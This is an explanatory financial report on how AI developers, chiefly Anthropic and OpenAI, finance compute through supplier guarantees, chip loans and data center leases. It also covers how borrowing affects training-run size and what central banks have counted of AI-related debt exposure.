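Suppose lenders think Anthropic has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and expect to lose half their money if it does. Their expected loss is 2.5% a year, and they would want at least that much extra interest. If Broadcom guarantees the debt, they lose money only if both companies fail. If the slump that ruined Anthropic had a one-in-ten chance of ruining Broadcom too, the expected loss would fall to 0.25% a year.

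The A2 and B notes give real prices for this difference. On a $10 billion loan repaid in five equal yearly payments:

| Interest rate | Yearly payment, $ billion | Total interest, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5%, without Broadcom | 2.54 | 2.69 |
| 5.75%, with Broadcom | 2.36 | 1.79 |

The saving is about $180 million a year, or $900 million in total. On the $30 billion that Broadcom supports, it would be about $2.7 billion. Epoch AI points out that the gap is an upper bound on the guarantee's value, because the A2 lenders also get paid before the B lenders.

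At the lower rate, the same yearly payment supports a loan only 8% larger. As with Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, Broadcom's support probably matters more for how much investors will lend than for the rate they charge. Investors lent $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's promise and the racks, and nearly seven times as much when Broadcom also backed the loan.

### The data centers

Fluidstack is a cloud company that builds and runs AI clusters. At each site, a project company borrows from investors, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the data center. The developers already had land, permits and power connections.

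| Site | Developer | Megawatts | Debt, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 | 1.30 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.70 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.18 |

Developers borrowed about $13 billion per gigawatt for the last two sites, similar to the cost of Meta's campuses, and about $8 billion per gigawatt for the first three. The developers of the first three may have put in more of their own money or built more cheaply.

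Lake Mariner, in western New York, is the best-documented case. TeraWulf, which also mines bitcoin, signed three ten-year leases there in August 2025, with Fluidstack as the tenant. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's lawyers, puts the rent at about $6.7 billion and Google's guarantee at $3.2 billion, equal to the project's debt. The rent averages $670 million a year. Repaying the debt over ten years at its 7.75% interest rate would take about $470 million of that, leaving TeraWulf $200 million a year for running costs and profit.

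If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease does. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund the buildings' completion. Epoch AI thinks this construction risk, along with the limits on Google's support, explains why Lake Mariner's lenders charged two percentage points more than the A2 lenders.

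TeraWulf planned to open the first 40 megawatts in the first half of 2026 and more than 200 by the end of the year, according to cryptonewz's *TeraWulf Jumps 22% on $3.7B AI Hosting Deal* (2025). TipRanks reported that a further 160-megawatt building was due in the second half of the year. The Abernathy site in Texas was due in the same period (Trade The News' *TeraWulf and Fluidstack form 25-year HPC joint venture* (2025)). Fluidstack has made a 25-year commitment there worth $9.5 billion, and Google guarantees $1.3 billion, according to TeraWulf's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

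These leases last two to five times as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips. Fluidstack will need Anthropic or another customer to fill the buildings with newer chips in the early 2030s. Anthropic has started to sign long leases itself. In July 2026 TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, worth about $19 billion, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

At Lake Mariner's rent, a gigawatt of buildings costs about $1.8 billion a year. Chips add $8.2 billion, bringing the total to about $10 billion before electricity and Fluidstack's fees. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle averages $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, including electricity and site operations.

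### Broadcom's larger promises

Broadcom has added much more support since Epoch AI published its essay in August. On October 26, 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a second vehicle that will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The three banks are arranging the first-ranking debt, and Blackstone alone has committed to the second-ranking debt. Broadcom supports an amount equal to the first-ranking debt and does not cover the second-ranking debt. If first-ranking debt makes up about 87% of the $63 billion, the same share as in the first deal, Broadcom has promised up to $55 billion more.

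Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a contract under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes pay 9% in normal conditions and 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Anthropic pays no interest in cash along the way, because Broadcom adds it to the principal each quarter. After five years, $1 billion of rent paid this way would have grown to:

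$1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

The 9% rate is close to the 8.5% on the B notes, so Broadcom is charging roughly what outside investors charge to rely on Anthropic to pay. Anthropic gains time, since it can train and sell models on the chips for years before it pays for them.

Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' account in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). As a supplier, Broadcom profits when Anthropic leases more chips, but as a creditor it would want Anthropic to spend cautiously.

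### What Google and Broadcom gain and risk

Broadcom gains chip sales. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Anthropic would bring it $21 billion of AI revenue in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. Broadcom's promises could reach $126 billion, twice that revenue. They consist of guarantees of $29 billion and about $55 billion, plus $42 billion of notes. Some of the notes may cover the same equipment as the guarantees, and Broadcom would lose less if someone bought the racks. But it had only $19.6 billion of cash in May, according to its quarterly report.

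Broadcom would find it hard to reuse the racks because it doesn't run a large cloud business. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips, because they work best for companies that have adapted their software to them. Google is the most obvious buyer and would have a strong bargaining position. Broadcom also said in April 2026 that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its "continued commercial success".

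Google earns money from TPU hardware and cloud services, and its parent, Alphabet, counts TPU hardware agreements in its backlog of cloud contracts, which Cape Fear Advisors put at $462.3 billion. In return for the Lake Mariner guarantee, Google also received warrants that would give it about 14% of TeraWulf.

Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when Anthropic lists its shares, which would make the stake worth $250 billion to $280 billion before any dilution. The total debt on the five data centers is about 6% of the stake's value, so if Anthropic failed, Google would lose far more on its shares than on its guarantees. It could also use the empty buildings for its own chips if it still needed the space.

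Google may invest more in Anthropic, but Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets that Anthropic redacted from the published contract. That money will be hardest to get if growth disappoints. The guarantees, by contrast, pay out only after a default, but the payments go to lenders, not Anthropic.

### How Anthropic plans to pay

Anthropic's other contracts are larger than the two financings Epoch AI describes. The table lists the terms known by the summer of 2026, mainly from InterCapital, AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

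| Supplier | Commitment, $ billion | Capacity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 100 | Up to 5 gigawatts | Ten years |
| SpaceX | Up to 45 | – | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice to leave |
| Microsoft | 30 | – | – |
| CoreWeave | 6.8, as reported | – | Several years |
| Google and Broadcom | Not published | About 3.5 gigawatts | 2027 to 2031 |

Headline sums can overstate what Anthropic owes. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month but can cancel with 90 days' notice, so it is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

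Anthropic gave fuller totals when it filed to list its shares in October. Its commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft alone came to at least $389.9 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Estimates of the total range from Tully's $630 billion for seven contracts to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), partly because they treat chip leases differently. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of these commitments, or 70% of Tully's total.

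Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from nearly 150% to 45%. Computing power cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and the business generated $3.9 billion of cash over the first half.

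Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $67 billion. If the $441 billion fell due evenly, payments would be $44 billion a year over ten years or $88 billion a year over five. To keep compute at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need $92 billion to $183 billion of revenue a year, or 1.4 to 2.7 times its current pace. It achieved similar growth within six months this year, but new contracts would increase the revenue it needs.

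Anthropic also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected the share listing to raise another $100 billion. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). This spending is likely to rise because Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centers that other companies operate.

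Anthropic lists the size of its commitments as a risk in its prospectus. It says "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them, but expects its growth rate to decline. Most of its customers pay by usage and can cut back or leave with little notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, equal to 2% of the commitments Anthropic cannot cancel. To narrow the gap, Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

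## How much borrowing raises the largest training run

At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using far more equipment than all its past spending would have bought, because cloud companies had paid for the rest. Anthropic had spent about $9.7 billion on compute, made up of $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and a reported $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion upfront, so $9.7 billion would have paid for about a quarter of a gigawatt. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, more than five times as much. OpenAI is a rival, so its estimate deserves some caution, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a single Indiana campus, which Amazon built mainly for Anthropic, at over 0.6 gigawatts.

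### Equipment bought with cash and with loans

Suppose a developer can spend B dollars a year on equipment that lasts n years. If it borrows at interest rate i and repays each loan in equal yearly instalments over the equipment's life, it can have in use equipment with a total purchase price of:

B × (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ) ÷ i

At 8% over five years, this comes to about 4B. The rate is in the middle of the range in the deals above, from 5.75% with Broadcom's backing to 9% for CoreWeave's loan on OpenAI's contract. Five years is the length of Anthropic's chip lease and of most chip loans. It makes little difference whether the developer borrows or rents from a company that does, because the rent has to cover the owner's loan payments.

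A developer that pays cash has whatever it bought in the last n years. If its budget grows at a rate g each year, that is:

B × (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + … + 1/(1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹)

With a budget that doubles every year (g = 100%) and five-year equipment, the sum is (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16)B, or about 1.9B. Borrowing therefore gives this developer 4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2.1 times as much equipment. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates. The last column assumes lenders cover only 70% of the price, as in CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, and the developer pays the other 30% from the same budget.

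| Growth in yearly budget | Cash buyer's equipment | Financed equipment | Ratio | Ratio with 30% down payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0B | 4.0B | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 3.4B | 4.0B | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.9B | 4.0B | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 200% | 1.5B | 4.0B | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Starting from nothing | 1.0B | 4.0B | 4.0 | 2.1 |

These ratios are an original calculation and do not come from any company or research group.

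A company with a flat budget ends up with less equipment if it borrows, because interest takes about a fifth of its money. Borrowing and paying cash buy the same amount when the budget grows by about 13% a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. At those rates, borrowing would give them about 2.7 and 3.0 times as much equipment, respectively, as paying cash. The hyperscalers' operating cash flow has grown by about 23% a year, so the same kind of borrowing would raise their capacity by less than a fifth.

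### Borrowing mainly brings capacity forward

The loan's effect is clearest when the annual budget is flat. The next table compares two new developers that each spend $20 billion a year. One buys equipment with cash, and the other borrows $80 billion at the start and spends its $20 billion a year on repayments. The middle column accounts for better chips. Computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so money spent later buys more.

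| Year | Cash buyer's equipment, $ billion | The same, counted in first-year computing power | Borrower's equipment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 46 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 124 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 181 | 80 |

The borrower starts with four times as much computing power as the cash buyer, who catches up in the third year and has more than twice as much as the borrower in the fifth. The loan may still be worth the cost to a company that believes the first two years will decide whether it keeps up with its rivals.

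If the budget keeps growing, the cash buyer stays behind the borrower by a fairly constant amount of time. When the budget doubles every year, the cash buyer reaches the borrower's current level about 12 months later. The delay is about nine months at 25% growth and about 11 months at 200%. So borrowing puts a growing developer around a year ahead, but it does not make the developer's capacity grow any faster after that, because each further increase needs a larger budget to repay a larger loan.

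### What the calculation leaves out

The interest rate affects the ratio less than the equipment's life does. If the budget doubles every year, the ratio is about 2.2 at 5.75% interest and 1.8 at 14.5%, which is roughly what CoreWeave's junk bonds pay. If chips last only three years and lenders want their money back in that time, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

Calculating spending in yearly steps probably understates the gain for developers whose budgets grow fast, because it counts the cash buyer's purchases for the whole year as if they were made on the first day. If both developers spread their payments evenly through the year, the ratio rises to about 3.0 for a budget that doubles each year and 4.6 for one that triples. The borrower's head start is then closer to a year and a half.

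The formula omits other costs that reduce the gain from borrowing. Running a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.9 billion a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a cloud company adds its own profit to the rent. Buildings increase the gain, because they last much longer than five years and lenders will wait longer to be repaid for them. The formula also assumes that the developer repays everything during the equipment's life. Alphabet's bonds allow far more borrowing for the same yearly payment, but the company still owes the principal after the chips wear out.

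Despite these simplifications, the formula fits Anthropic's payments fairly well. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts would cost $53 billion. It reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. Each dollar of yearly payments therefore gave it the use of about $4.40 of equipment and buildings, close to the formula's $4. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's capacity was growing during the quarter and the Amazon and Google chips it rents may cost less than Nvidia's.

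The formula also treats the price of equipment as fixed, which is reasonable for one developer but not for the whole industry. If every developer borrows and chipmakers can't produce more, the extra money raises prices. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A 30% higher price would cut a ratio of 2.1 to about 1.6.

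### From total capacity to one run

Suppose the new developer with $20 billion a year devotes a fifth of its capacity to one training run for a full year. At 8% over five years, each $4 of equipment costs about $1 a year. If the developer paid cash, it has $20 billion of equipment, and the run uses $4 billion of it at a cost of about $1 billion. If it borrowed, it has $80 billion of equipment, and the run uses $16 billion of it at a cost of about $4 billion. For a developer that paid cash but had doubled its budget every year for five years, the run would cost about $1.9 billion.

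A fifth of a year's compute is a lot for one run. The best evidence on actual shares comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. It compares the cost of the final runs behind released models with the developer's total spending on R&D compute, which includes experiments, synthetic data and models it never released.

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
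|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched that spending with the models that each company released about a quarter later, and estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. They then converted operations into money:

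cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed chips that can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Neither the achieved speed nor the price is known precisely, so they drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times.

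The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without that model, the share falls to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind the model. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over two years. Assuming one year would raise OpenAI's share to about 12%, and assuming four would lower it to about 7%. All three are shares of cost. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations, because chips work closer to full speed in them than in experiments.

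Developers also need compute to serve users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on that in 2024, so its final runs took about 7% of all its compute spending. In 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they took about 5% of the total. At 5% to 7%, a developer with $20 billion a year would spend $1 billion to $1.4 billion on final runs if it borrowed, and $250 million to $350 million in its first year if it paid cash. Those sums cover all of the year's final runs, so the largest would cost less.

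A developer could put more into one run only by taking chips from other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, on a run that would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He thought that "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments. That run would have used about an eighth of a year's compute. A $4 billion run would use a fifth of a $20 billion budget, so it is near the top of what a developer with that budget would plausibly spend.

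Loans may push the share down further. A developer that has promised fixed payments for five years needs paying users to cover them, and serving those users takes chips away from training.

### The largest runs so far

Extra computing power has not always led to larger runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra training to teach a model to reason, done after the main phase, improved results at much lower cost. It did not yet have the data or the time to apply this method to a larger model while rivals were gaining on it.

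OpenAI increased the compute it used for its next generation, as Epoch AI had expected. It trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and reports plans to bring 400,000 online for future models.

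OpenAI has not published the cost of the run, but one can estimate it roughly. With its share of the server and other equipment, a Grace Blackwell chip draws about 2.1 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 0.21 gigawatts. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle averages $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, the cluster would cost:

0.21 gigawatts × $13.3 billion ≈ $2.8 billion a year

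A three-month run would then cost about $0.7 billion, and a six-month run about $1.4 billion. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so even the six-month run would use less than 3% of that.

Earlier runs were cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost of between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean of about $390 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million and GPT-4.5 slightly less.

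Financing matters more for the cluster than for the training run. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the site for Astra's 100,000 chips would cost about $8 billion, and one for 400,000 similar chips about $32 billion. Paying $32 billion upfront would use almost two-thirds of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget, while renting the same cluster at Oracle's average price would take about $11 billion a year, a little over a fifth. OpenAI may well choose newer chips with different prices, but the proportions would be similar.

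Other developers have enough chips for such runs. Epoch AI's newest estimates by developer, published in September 2026, cover chips in use at the end of 2025, measured in units of one H100's computing power.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, thousands | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
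| SpaceX's AI business (xAI) | 615 | 551–700 |

Astra's 100,000 chips have about as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. That is 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its fleet at the time of the run if the fleet has kept quadrupling. Epoch AI's range is narrowest for xAI because it knows a lot about xAI's main data centers in Memphis. Its estimate for OpenAI is based on the power capacity that the company disclosed. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's equipment its AI lab may use.

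### What the gain is worth in time

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost of the final runs for 45 leading models. They counted electricity and the share of the hardware's value that each run used up, and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a doubling takes:

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 0.79 years

or about ten months. A developer whose borrowing doubles its largest run therefore reaches that size about ten months earlier than the trend would suggest. The table converts the earlier ratios in the same way.

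| Growth in yearly budget | Ratio | Months of trend growth | Ratio with 30% down payment | Months of trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 200% | 2.7 | 13 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Starting from nothing | 4.0 | 19 | 2.1 | 10 |

The conversion assumes that a developer gives the same share of its compute to the largest run regardless of how it pays for the equipment. If most of the financed chips serve users, the gain in months is smaller.

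The trend is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimate that costs grow between 2.0-fold and 3.1-fold a year, so doubling spending is equivalent to seven to 12 months of growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the full paper behind the study, reports similar growth of about 2.5-fold a year using cloud rental prices for the same kind of runs.

Costs may have grown more slowly since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. At that rate, costs double about every year, so doubling the spending on a run would equal about 12 months of growth. The database covers only some models, and the series ends before Astra's release.

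The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so it doubled about every 13 months. The cost of training runs grew faster, at 2.4-fold a year, partly because runs also got about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the growth in hardware cost by the growth in run length gives about 2.7-fold a year, more than enough to account for the rise in run costs. A developer can therefore enlarge a run without more borrowing by using the same cluster for longer, but a run of several years would produce an outdated model.

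In 2020, well before these deals, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by 2025 and that spending would then double roughly every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of US economic output. On that path the largest run of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion, the top of the rough range for Astra, so her estimate of the cost was close, if a little early. Her growth rate after 2025, about 1.4-fold a year, looks low so far. If Astra cost $0.7 billion and run costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would pass her path by 2028.

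### Is money the limit?

Cottier and colleagues warned in 2024 that investment could become a bottleneck, because developers would struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believed that AI would pay off. Two years later Epoch AI studied Anthropic's borrowing and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so Epoch AI expected developers could finance much larger projects. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described their $35 billion deal as the first on a platform that would support more than 20 gigawatts for several developers through 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost around $700 billion.

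Events since August support the conclusion. The second chip vehicle for Anthropic, announced 11 weeks later, was nearly twice as large as the first. Anthropic also has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures Tully found in its prospectus. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 3.2 gigawatts outright, more than twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

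One developer's success is limited evidence about the others, though, and Broadcom guaranteed most of the chip loan. The case therefore shows that a developer can borrow on this scale if a supplier with a strong balance sheet will guarantee the debt to make the sale. OpenAI has a harder task, because investors will have to cover its cash burn before it can put more of its own money into chips. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027.

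The first argument for physical limits is the supply of chips. Chipmakers' sales, measured in computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2025 the bottlenecks in production were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Large orders encourage suppliers to build more factories, but building them takes time. Borrowing today may therefore mostly raise prices now and increase the supply of chips in a few years.

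Sites with permits and a large power connection are scarce too, and Epoch AI thinks this is why Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers at once. Anthropic has also signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that won't start until between 2028 and 2031, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The prospectus describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first.

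In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand despite record capital spending, and in November Epoch AI still described chip demand as exceeding supply. The shortage may be easing, though, as a headline in The Information late in the year refers to unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Servers can go unsold during a shortage if buyers have no powered buildings to put them in, but falling rents suggest that demand for compute itself is weakening. If demand kept weakening, lenders' willingness to fund new clusters would matter more than the supply of chips.

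Even with plentiful credit, OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing faster than the chip industry for long. They used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they would need all of it in under three and a half years.

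Beyond that point, the developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically. In July, analysts expected the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure to level off at about $1.2 trillion in 2028.

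## What happens if AI revenue or lending falls short

Six of the seven arrangements create debts or long leases, and AI revenue has to cover most of the payments. If that revenue falls short, a different company bears the loss in each case.

| Arrangement | Who owes money | What would cause a loss | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and Alphabet's bonds | The companies themselves | AI investment earns less than it cost | Their shareholders |
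| Meta's Hyperion campus | The vehicle owes lenders; Meta owes rent | Meta leaves and the campus has lost value | The venture's owners, then Meta as guarantor |
| Oracle's contract with OpenAI | OpenAI owes Oracle; Oracle owes landlords and bondholders | OpenAI stops paying or does not renew | Oracle's shareholders |
| Chip loans for CoreWeave and xAI | CoreWeave's subsidiaries; the Valor vehicle | A customer stops paying, or old chips rent for too little | Shareholders of CoreWeave and of the vehicle |
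| Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio | OpenAI owes rent to SB Energy, which owes lenders | OpenAI defaults on a finished building and no new tenant pays enough | SB Energy's owners, then Nvidia |
| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Nobody borrows; AMD owes shares | OpenAI orders fewer chips than AMD prepared to supply | AMD's shareholders |
| Support for Anthropic | The chip vehicle and five data center companies | Anthropic or Fluidstack stops paying | The owners and the B lenders, then Broadcom or Google |

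Shareholders take the first losses in almost every arrangement. Where a large technology company has provided a guarantee, it takes losses next, before the main lenders. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, concludes that such companies may absorb the losses of weaker firms, so their exposure is larger than their balance sheets suggest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

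The timing of a loss depends on how long the debt lasts compared with the equipment and the customer's contract.

| Years | Debt or lease | Asset | Customer's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' dollar bonds | 16.5 on average | Servers 6, buildings 7 to 40 | None pledged |
| Hyperion | Until 2049 | Buildings, 20 or more | 4, renewable up to 20 |
| Oracle's data center leases | 15 to 19 | Buildings, 20 or more | About 5 |
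| CoreWeave's loan for Meta | 6 | Chips, 6 by CoreWeave's accounts | At least as long as the loan |
| CoreWeave's loan of August 2026 | 5 | Chips, 6 by CoreWeave's accounts | 3 on average |
| xAI's chips | About 5 | Chips, 3 to 6 | 5 |
| Ohio campus | Up to 20 | Buildings, 20 or more | 20 |
| Anthropic's chips | About 5 | Chips, 3 to 6 | 5 |

Oracle's debt outlasts its customer's contract, as does CoreWeave's August loan, so both companies will need another customer when those contracts end. Companies will need another lender if their debt falls due before the contract ends.

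### The same customers behind different deals

Four of the seven cases depend at least partly on OpenAI. An investor who owned Oracle's bonds, part of CoreWeave's July 2025 loan and SB Energy's debt would hold claims on three borrowers, but OpenAI's failure could damage all three.

| Customer | Arrangements that depend on it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle's contract, reportedly $300 billion; Microsoft's $250 billion contract; CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of July 2025; Nvidia's $30 billion of shares and its guarantee of up to $105 billion; AMD's 6-gigawatt order |
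| Anthropic | $34.5 billion of debt for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers; the second chip vehicle, of $63 billion; up to $42 billion of notes from Broadcom; reportedly part of CoreWeave's August 2026 loan |
| Meta | $27.3 billion of debt at Hyperion and $12.5 billion in El Paso; CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan; $2.3 billion of notes from the developer CleanSpark |

Meta can pay for computing power from its advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely partly on investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that large cloud companies and chipmakers held more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups. The sum is small for the suppliers but essential to the recipients, who will eventually need to replace it with revenue from customers, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing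 obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

### What central banks have counted

The Fed first examined AI financing closely in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures.

| Federal Reserve estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | More than $680 billion |
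| Public debt of this kind outstanding | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven companies have signed but not started | More than $1 trillion |
| The same companies' guarantees and contract commitments | More than $2 trillion |
| The largest US banks' exposure | Close to $1 trillion |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The $680 billion is about five times what borrowers issued for this purpose in all of 2023. The hyperscalers' own bonds, at roughly $300 billion for 2026, make up less than half of the $680 billion. Advanced computing accounts for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that companies outside finance issued this year, up from less than 6% in 2023.

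The $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and contracts is much larger than the seven companies' recorded debt of roughly $800 billion, but the Fed cautions against comparing the two directly. Its figure is undiscounted, which means that a dollar due in 2045 counts the same as a dollar due next month. Suppose a company signs a 20-year lease at $5 billion a year. The lease adds $100 billion to the Fed's total. If the company instead borrowed the money for the same building at 5% and repaid it with the same $5 billion a year, it would record a debt of only:

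$5 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $62 billion

On the same method, $1 trillion of rent spread evenly over 15 years is worth about $690 billion today.

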